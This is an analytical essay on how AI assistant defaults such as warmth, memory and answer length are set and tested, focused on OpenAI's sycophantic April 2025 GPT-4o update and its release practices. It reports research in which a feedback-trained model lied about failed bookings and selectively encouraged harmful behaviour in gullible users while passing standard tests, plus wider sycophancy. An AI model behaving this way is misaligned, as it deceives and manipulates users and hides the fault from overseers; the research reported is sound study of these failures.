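A better test would change one default for some people, leave it unchanged for others and follow both groups for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this for persona and memory together in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their 2,028 British participants were to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants like ChatGPT.

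To vary the persona, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted a fixed amount of it while the model was writing, which gave five versions from cold to very warm. This is more reliable than a system prompt instruction because users can't talk the model out of it.

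The warmer versions made people sadder than the colder ones did when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. Self-reported reliance, meaning that people acted on the AI's advice or wished they could consult it between sessions, rose by 2.7 points. People also saw the assistant as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging at first, but this lead shrank to 4 points over the month. People didn't find the warmer versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better.

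Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more developed this pattern. I would treat this estimate with some caution because the increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sorry that something is ending without being unable to give it up.

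The effects peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the model became effusive. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from unmodified Llama to that peak. A company that sets warmth by what users like best may therefore end up close to the level that makes them most attached.

Memory had a much smaller effect. Half the participants used a model that had notes on their earlier conversations and was instructed to use them. They clearly noticed, but memory made no significant difference to how much they liked the model or how they felt after a month. It moved their view of the assistant about 3 points towards "friend" and made AI seem slightly more conscious. The trial didn't test whether memory made the advice worse, so these results are consistent with the finding that a memory profile can make a model more sycophantic.

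*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding about closeness from a trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that remembered their earlier sessions, one that had a summary of a survey they had filled in, or one with no personal information. Feelings of closeness and views of the model's competence depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, and memory had different effects from the survey summary.

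Akbulut and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as those sycophancy produced over three weeks. Five days is also a short time for an assistant to learn about a user.

Randomised trials lasting weeks provide evidence on persona and memory, and that evidence is more worrying for persona. None of these trials varied response length or follow-up prompts. The experiments on explanation length took a single session, and the ones on companion apps' farewells measured what happened after one goodbye. They can't establish whether people who get long answers for a month stop checking them, or whether people get used to closing offers and ignore them.

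### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

OpenAI addresses emotional dependence in the Model Spec's October 2025 section on respecting real-world ties. This root-level rule prohibits language that isolates users or makes them emotionally reliant on the assistant. That level is unusual for a rule about how an assistant talks to people, since OpenAI uses it mostly for prohibitions on things like causing physical harm or breaking the law. The assistant isn't supposed to act as a possessive companion, even if a user asks for one and has a memory profile full of affectionate chats.

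The rule fits the evidence on persona well, since a model that claims to have missed the user is using the sort of language that made people more attached in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It fits the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues less well, because their sycophantic chatbot made people's friends seem like harder work just by agreeing with them. OpenAI would have to rely on its separate guidance against sycophancy to address that effect. The heavy users in the MIT trial who became more dependent while discussing impersonal topics may never have seen a sentence that the rule forbids.

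OpenAI can check single answers for isolating language, but dependence develops over weeks. To find out whether the rule reduces dependence, the company would need another trial like the one it ran with MIT, this time comparing models trained with and without the rule.

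## Whether user approval can justify a default

Companies rely heavily on users' reactions when they choose a default, partly because they can find out within days whether users like a change, whereas a month-long trial is slow and expensive. There is also a respectable argument that they should.

### The case for letting users decide

Adults generally know what they want from an assistant. Someone who asks for encouragement after a bad day knows better than a product team how bad the day was. If the company withholds encouragement for the user's own good, it is guessing at what would help, and its guesses will tend to reflect the tastes of its staff. OpenAI's employees had this argument in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when they debated whether to let Replika, a companion app, keep using the company's models. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New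 York Times report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), some employees thought it was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

A protective decision can also take away something people value. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima in February 2026. Anyone who thinks a less warm assistant would have been better for him needs good evidence.

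Finally, users can leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and was struggling with its rate of subscriber cancellations. A company that forces an unpopular default on people will lose some of them to a rival.

### Four kinds of approval

User approval can mean several things. In April 2025, someone jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that it "has potential". Suppose a different user asks the same question seriously.

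A thumbs-up records how a user feels about one answer in the moment, and only if they choose to click. A side-by-side choice is more informative because the user sees an alternative, perhaps a more critical one. But they still choose within seconds and without knowing which answer is right.

Return visits measure behaviour, so the company's figures improve if the user comes back the next day to design the menu. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits often do show this, but people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because yesterday's answer didn't work.

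Considered judgement is what the user would think of the advice a year later, with the lease and the accounts on the table.

The argument that adults know what they want is mostly an argument for respecting their considered judgement. A company can easily collect millions of clicks, choices and visits, but these justify a default only to the extent that they match what users would think on reflection. OpenAI found in April 2025 that such data and users' considered judgement can differ widely.

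### The update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. Its engineers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them into one model. In its second account of the episode, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that the April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. These changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

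One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers.

In review, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though it had instructed models not to flatter people in its Model Spec. Despite the testers' concerns, the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later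 called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as Fortune reported.

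In its first, simpler account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", so users' clicks may not have been the only cause. OpenAI itself described its findings as an early assessment.

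### What later reporting added

OpenAI didn't specify which of its A/B test measures had counted most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a partial account. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. According to four employees, the one it chose, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

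OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing. Even so, a team discussing sycophancy by name would have given its managers more to go on than a vague feeling.

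The rollback didn't restore a neutral assistant either. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known as GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic.

Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. People involved credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. An earlier Journal article, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, says the method was called "local user preference optimization" internally and that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily with it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.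 Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up signal therefore increased OpenAI's existing reliance on user preferences.

Users in the A/B test liked a model that flattered them, but other users noticed the problem within two days of release and complained until OpenAI acted. Perhaps flattery is easier to recognise when it is addressed to somebody else, as it was for people on social media who saw screenshots of ChatGPT praising a soggy cereal café. If so, public criticism can reveal faults that private ratings miss, at least when people find the faults funny enough to share.

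### How a small change in weight can pick a different answer

OpenAI hasn't published how it weights its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how adding one could turn a candid assistant into a flattering one. Suppose that a candid answer about the café scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

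Candid: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

Flattering: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w* = 0.7 + 0.25*w*

The two answers score the same when 0.2 = 0.75*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes about 0.27. Approval can decide the result even when it makes up much less than half of the score, because the answers differ more on approval than on the primary signal.

This also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail when combined. If one change to training gives approval a weight of 0.15, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.83 to 0.74. A second change that adds another 0.15 would be just as harmless by itself. Together, the two changes raise the weight to 0.30, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.775 to 0.75.

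The weight approval needs to overturn the primary signal depends on the question. For a question about a drug dose, the primary signal might put the correct answer 0.6 ahead, and approval would need a weight of about 0.52 to overturn it. Whether to forgive a sister has no answer to check, so the gap might be only 0.05, and a weight of about 0.08 would be enough. Flattery should therefore appear first in personal advice. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus.

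### When people take more than they want

OpenAI may have made this mistake without putting growth ahead of its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company could make the same mistake while caring only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it out of kindness, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

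Their model of online platforms, such as social media feeds, gives each user a patient side and an impulsive side. The user goes through a series of items. After each one, the patient side wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering the impulsive side, which takes another regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If *v* is the average value of an item that the patient side wants and *W* is what the user could have gained by doing something else instead, then on average

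items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term in each formula covers the items the user takes on impulse, which make the visit longer and reduce what the user gets out of it. The table shows the results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
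| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows look identical to a company that measures the length of visits, even though users in one get twice as much out of the product as they did at the start and users in the other get nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the company makes the product any more moreish than that, the user stops visiting.

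This weakens the argument that people abandon defaults they dislike. In the model, users leave only when a visit is worth less to them than the alternative, so a company can take away nearly all of the benefit before it loses anyone. A good rival product raises *W* and makes users leave sooner, but competition helps much less if the rivals are also trying to lengthen visits. Leaving also means giving up the whole product, so someone who finds ChatGPT's closing offers tiresome but likes everything else will probably stay.

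Kleinberg and colleagues accept that people may value content they can't resist, and that up to a point more of it leaves them better off. In their model, the patient side's preferences count as the person's real ones. Someone who believes adults should choose for themselves might dispute this, since a person who stays up late talking to a chatbot may think the evening was worth the lost sleep.

Long visits are an even worse guide to usefulness for assistants than for feeds. A teaser at the end of an answer raises *p*, much like the next video in a feed. But a complete answer to a question about a rental deposit may end the visit after one message, so an assistant can become more useful while people spend less time with it.

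### Training a model on thumbs-up clicks

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations with other language models, which simulated the users.

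In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and after training it often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use, and gave good ratings when it supported the temptation. The model learned to encourage these temptations within a few rounds of training.

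Not everyone would realistically reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users gave these ratings, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% properly. It could identify these users from details in their background, which usually implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held even when the background didn't mention gullibility. In April 2025, by contrast, ChatGPT flattered almost everyone, which is why people noticed so quickly.

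Averages would hide a problem of this kind. Suppose a change doesn't affect 98% of users, but the other 2% click thumbs-up more often, even though on reflection they would rate the assistant two points lower out of five. The average rating on reflection would fall by only 0.04 points, and the average the company measures would rise. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the targeted model either.

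The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

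All the users were simulated, and the researchers built them to reward bad answers in these settings. The experiments therefore show what training does when some people respond in this way, but they don't measure how many people do. The models were also small, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The results became more credible when OpenAI's update later produced a milder version of the same behavior in a commercial product.

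Williams and colleagues point out that memory could make such targeting easier. If a saved note records that a user relies heavily on the model's advice, a model trained on approval could use the note to recognise that the user rarely pushes back.

### A hidden profile and a withdrawn feature

Users' disapproval can also lead companies to remove features that would be good for users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's account of how ChatGPT's memory came to hide its profiles of people. Parakhin wrote that the original plan was to let users see and edit their profiles. But people reacted badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles "had to" be hidden, and training to make the model more flattering followed. Parakhin admitted that his own profile had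 upset him.

Parakhin wasn't speaking for OpenAI, which didn't mention any of this in its two accounts of the April update, so this is best treated as one insider's recollection. If it is accurate, users had good reason to complain, because a few months of chats are a poor basis for calling anyone a narcissist. It would have been better to stop the software from making such judgements, or to let people delete them. Hiding the profile ended the complaints, but it left the judgement in place and took away the user's chance to correct it.

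ChatGPT's automatic switching between quick answers and slower reasoning is a less clear case. Fortune (2025) reported a backlash when the feature arrived with GPT-5. In December 2025, WIRED noticed in OpenAI's release notes that the company had removed it from the free and Go plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the removal to cost-cutting. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), OpenAI said the change was meant to give users more control over which model they use.

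That reason is hard to accept at face value. Free users could also choose a reasoning model before GPT-5, and hardly any did, so giving them back the choice mostly moved them back to the faster model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to equate speed with quality, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise.

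Users notice a wait more easily than a mistake, so their reactions will favour speed even where accuracy matters more to them. But most messages probably don't need much reasoning, and users don't want to wait for simple tasks like converting a recipe. OpenAI could measure how much accuracy is lost by taking questions that the old system would have sent to the reasoning model and comparing that model's answers with the faster model's.

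Popularity may also have become a weaker guide to quality in general. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that big improvements to the underlying model used to bring a surge in use, but that some staff then noticed a worrying change in how people reacted to these improvements. If people no longer use ChatGPT more when it gets smarter, a company that bases its decisions on usage has less reason to pay for better answers.

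### Retention and advertising

OpenAI's interest in daily use grew after the April rollback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

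In December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals". *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) reports that the memo also argued that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals and could now enjoy the benefits, which had included a significant rise in daily users, as shown on internal dashboards. Eight months after the rollback, OpenAI was returning to the same kind of evidence, having promised in the meantime to test for sycophancy before each release.

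Advertising adds a different incentive. OpenAI delayed ads during the code red to focus on improving ChatGPT (Associated Press, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*, 2025), then launched them in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

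Before there were adverts, an extra message from a free user used OpenAI's computing power and earned the company nothing directly. Now it can bring in money, and it also provides information for choosing adverts. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the advert system uses a language model to infer what a person wants over several turns of a conversation, then runs an auction. A closing question that keeps someone talking about a kitchen renovation could therefore make the next advert more valuable.

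OpenAI can now benefit even from the time users spend waiting. In October, it was testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT processes a request (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026), including picture adverts that run while it generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

An incentive isn't evidence that OpenAI has acted on it, and there are reasons to doubt that it has. ChatGPT's most sycophantic version came ten months before its first advert, so the wish for more users was enough to produce it. On 29 October 2026, eight days after announcing adverts in 26 more countries, OpenAI made answers on the free plan shorter and less flattering. A company that wanted only to keep people talking would be unlikely to do that. Advertising also helps to pay for free access, which matters a lot to people who can't afford a subscription.

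Because OpenAI introduces adverts country by country, outside researchers could look for an effect by using free accounts to ask the same questions before and after adverts arrive, then counting how many answers end with an offer or a teaser. They would need to do the same in countries where advertising had not changed, since OpenAI might have updated the model in the meantime.

### What could replace approval

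User approval is usually enough to justify defaults such as short paragraphs or recipes without emoji, if most people prefer them. It is a weaker justification when a default affects something users can't see or won't feel until later, such as accuracy or dependence.

**Delayed ratings.** A company could ask people to rate an answer a week or a month later, when its initial appeal has faded and they may know how things turned out. It wouldn't need to ask everyone, since Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of extra data can help a platform learn when engagement doesn't reflect benefit to users. But few people answer surveys, and those whom bad advice hurt most may already have left. Delay also doesn't help with people who never discover that they were misled. In the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave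 above-average ratings. People who have acted on advice, such as by opening the café, also have a reason to remember it as good.

The company could tell users the drawbacks of each option, for example by publishing error rates beside the warmth setting, and let them decide. No other method respects adults as much or fits the argument for letting users decide as well. However, the company must first measure those drawbacks, and most people never open the settings menu. Asking everybody on their first day would help with one or two settings, but people would click through a list of twenty without reading it. The company would still need a reason for the default it gives to people who don't choose.

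**Outcome measures.** A company could check how people fare rather than how they feel, such as whether they finished the task, whether the advice was correct, or whether they became lonelier over a month. This is the most direct test, and it is sometimes easy, as when checking whether computer code runs. It is much harder for personal matters. To learn whether its advice about quitting a job was good, OpenAI would have to follow the person's career, which few users would welcome. Somebody must also decide what counts as a good outcome, which again raises the worry about paternalism. And a model trained on an outcome measure can learn to score well without achieving the intended outcome. For example, the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would have scored very well on a measure of whether the user believed the trip was booked.

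A company that combines these measures still has to decide how much weight to give approval. A cautious rule would be to use approval only to choose between answers that do about equally well on the other measures. In the café example, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower on the primary signal, so the company would reject it however many people liked it. This rule works only if the other measures can detect flattery, and OpenAI's automated tests could not detect it in April 2025.

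## What it means for a default to be examined

A company can choose a default carefully and never measure what it does, or measure it thoroughly and publish nothing. The claim that defaults go unexamined is therefore too vague for a yes or no, and five grades make it easier to test:

1. Someone at the company chose the default deliberately.
2. The company published its reason.
3. It tested the effects before release.
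4. It measured them afterwards.
5. Outsiders could check the results.

A default can meet a later grade without meeting an earlier one. For example, nobody at OpenAI chose the goblin metaphors, but the company later measured how far they had spread. The table grades OpenAI, whose release notes give outsiders a long public record. It uses only public evidence, so OpenAI may have done better in private.

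| Default | Chosen | Reason published | Tested before release | Measured afterwards | Open to outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | Yes | For usefulness | No published results | Partly, through data that users donate |
| Persona | Yes | Sometimes | For sycophancy and, since October 2025, emotional reliance | In a trial with GPT-4o | Partly, through experiments on similar models |
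| Length | Partly | Rarely | No published results | For content that might break the rules | Length yes, effect on users hardly |
| Follow-up prompts | Partly | Rarely | No published results | No published results | Frequency yes, effect on users hardly |

"Partly" in the first column means that post-training had probably already pushed the models towards long answers and closing offers before OpenAI decided how much of either it wanted. The gaps are mostly in the later columns, because anyone can count the words in an answer or the offers at the end of it, but only OpenAI can give half its users a different ending and compare how the two groups fare.

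### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

After withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI described how it had been reviewing models and what it would change. Until then, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

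Three of OpenAI's promises matter most for defaults. It would treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would test for sycophancy before release. And it would announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to the views of staff who talk to each model before launch.

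Outsiders can't check the first promise, because a blocked launch leaves no public record. The release notes list no blocked launches, but companies rarely announce products they decided not to release.

There is some evidence that OpenAI kept the second. It checked the warmer version of GPT-5 from August 2025 for sycophancy, using the tests described in GPT-5's system card, the report on testing that a company publishes around a model's release.

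### Eighteen changes in the release notes

Anyone can check the third promise, at least in part, because OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT and for its models on separate pages. Releasebot has later entries from the models page, and its *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* has later entries from the ChatGPT page.

The count below runs from 9 May 2025 to 24 November 2026 and includes every change OpenAI described making to the tone, length, layout or follow-up questions of ChatGPT's written answers. It leaves out optional settings, voice, pictures and interactive elements, coding tools, the handling of people in distress, and models sold only with the Pro plan. A change that appears on both pages counts once.

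A reason is the problem or complaint that led to the change. A promise that conversations will "feel smoother" describes an aim, so it doesn't count as a reason. Evidence is any finding about the change from tests or users, with or without figures. A limitation is something that got worse or still goes wrong.

Eighteen changes qualify under these rules. The table lists 17 of them and omits a June 2025 change to the length of o4-mini's answers, which OpenAI disclosed only when it withdrew the change.

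| Date | Change in the answers | Page | Reason | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Longer when searching the web | ChatGPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 August 2025 | Warmer | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 September 2025 | Better formatted when searching the web | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| 12 November 2025 | More conversational, less jargon | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
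| 11 December 2025 | Clearer structure, important points first | ChatGPT | No | Yes | No |
| 22 January 2026 | More conversational | Both | No | No | No |
| 10 February 2026 | More measured | Both | No | No | No |
| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and dead ends | Both | Yes | No | No |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers | Both | No | No | No |
| 9 April 2026 | More natural (fallback model) | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
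| 5 May 2026 | Tighter, fewer follow-up questions | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| 28 May 2026 | Fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Both | No | No | No |
| 24 June 2026 | Less templated formatting | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| 6 July 2026 | Less repetitive (fallback model) | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| 6 August 2026 | More focused | ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| 29 October 2026 | More concise, less flattering | Models | No | No | No |
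| 23 November 2026 | Better at knowing when to follow up | ChatGPT | No | No | No |

OpenAI gave a reason for two of the 17 changes, evidence for three and a limitation for one. None of the evidence included a figure. It consisted of users preferring the new search, testers noticing clearer explanations, and the sycophancy tests on the warmer GPT-5.

Some of these judgements are debatable. With the August 2025 change, OpenAI said that making models warm without making them sycophantic was still a research problem. The warning is fair, but it applies to warmth in general and identifies no fault in the version OpenAI was releasing. In July 2026 OpenAI mentioned testing, but the results concerned personalisation and factual errors. In November 2026 it published many figures for GPT-6.2, including a rise from 62.5% to 78.1% in following instructions on hard prompts, but none on whether the model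 had got better at judging when to follow up. Counting all three generously would raise the count for evidence to five and the count for limitations to two.

OpenAI has done much better at announcing changes than at explaining them. It even announced the February 2026 update, which Altman described as "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). But release notes don't show changes that OpenAI never announced. The o4-mini case and the accidental cut to Extended thinking time both became known because something went wrong.

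Readers also need to know which page to check. The models page lists only seven of the 18 changes, and the ChatGPT page lists 16. The ChatGPT page omits o4-mini's new length and the shorter, less flattering answers of October 2026, so free-plan users who followed the ChatGPT notes wouldn't have learned why their answers had become shorter.

OpenAI seems to have soon stopped keeping its promise to explain limitations. On 7 June 2025, five weeks after making the promise, it released a new voice for paying users and, as promised, warned of unexpected changes in pitch and of rare sounds "resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". Six days later it warned that search answers might be longer. It stated no limitations for any of the 16 later changes in the table.

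Release notes are short and often link to something longer. In its note of 6 August 2026, OpenAI claimed "more reliable facts" without giving a figure, but in a separate post it reported an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. New models also have system cards, but at least seven of the changes adjusted a model already in use, which is the kind of update the promise was about. Even the shortest note has room for a sentence such as "it may now leave out warnings that some people need".

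In August 2024, OpenAI jokingly opened a release note on GPT-4o with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then admitted that it couldn't yet tell users exactly how the new answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. But it did say that it had made the update because users tended to prefer the new version in experiments and feedback. In its 2026 notes, OpenAI routinely described how the answers had changed but hardly ever gave its grounds for changing them. A user can now learn that ChatGPT has become "more measured", but not how OpenAI established that, or whether people made better decisions as a result.

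### What system cards measure

OpenAI published its first test of emotional reliance in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. The test compared the default model of 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it on 3 October. Another language model graded whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI had deliberately made the August model warmer, and it created this set of tests with the October update. The warmer default had therefore been in use for seven weeks before OpenAI could use them to check whether the model's answers encouraged attachment. The tests also cover only what the model writes, so they don't measure whether a compliant answer is one of forty that somebody reads that evening.

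OpenAI builds the "production benchmarks" in these cards around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Releasebot records that 91% to 94% of GPT-6.2's answers in one set of challenging conversations met the safety policies, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. Failures in that set therefore fell by more than half, but the remaining 6% to 9% isn't an estimate of how often everyday answers break the rules.

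OpenAI has extended these tests since 2025. The card for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 includes the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. It also covers tests of mental health conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. GPT-6.2 did significantly better than GPT-6 on the tests for teenagers, and emotional reliance was among the areas that improved most. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

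Anthropic reports more about its models' manner, including changes for the worse. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Either fault could harm someone with a reasonable plan to open a café, but a company that measured only flattery would have recorded only the improvement. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that answers were too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. Both are the sort of known limitation that OpenAI promised to include in its notes.

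Neither company appears to have published how sycophancy changes when memory is on. This gap matters because a memory profile made several leading models excuse users far more often in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The cards also don't seem to cover whether ending a reply with an offer helps users. Anthropic has a separate post on protecting users' wellbeing, but it concentrates on sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm.

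### Testing the model or the product

OpenAI runs its production benchmarks on the model without ChatGPT's safeguards. This is a sensible way to test whether the model is safe by itself, since safeguards can fail. But users get the model with a system prompt and perhaps a memory profile.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how much difference this makes, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Some ran through ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and others through the API, which outside developers use. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. The results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API, and the researchers concluded that automated testing through the API isn't enough to assess how chatbots affect people. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions.

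If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each combination of model and route had only 14, so the study is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. It still casts doubt on a good deal of research, including several of the experiments on memory and warmth, because that research couldn't use the commercial products.

Anthropic also tests some behaviour in its own app, and the results show how much a default can matter. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer website. Anthropic again found that safety instructions in that prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful situations. A business that builds its own service on the same model has to write its own prompt, and may not know it needs such instructions.

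Letting outsiders test defaults is a strong reason to publish system prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, so a researcher can run the model with and without a particular line and see how that line changes the responses. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025. This let outsiders read the line about politically incorrect claims in July, though xAI removed it only after Grok had praised Hitler. Publication makes such tests possible, but someone still has to run them quickly.

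OpenAI is less open about ChatGPT's prompt. In January 2026, it changed the prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but its release note described only the intended effect and included none of the wording. People who want the text have to extract it from the model, as users did in August 2025, and can't be sure that what they get is genuine. Publishing the prompt might help people get round safety instructions, but a company could withhold those and still publish its instructions on warmth, length and closing questions. Even a complete prompt would not show the effects of post-training, which probably matter more.

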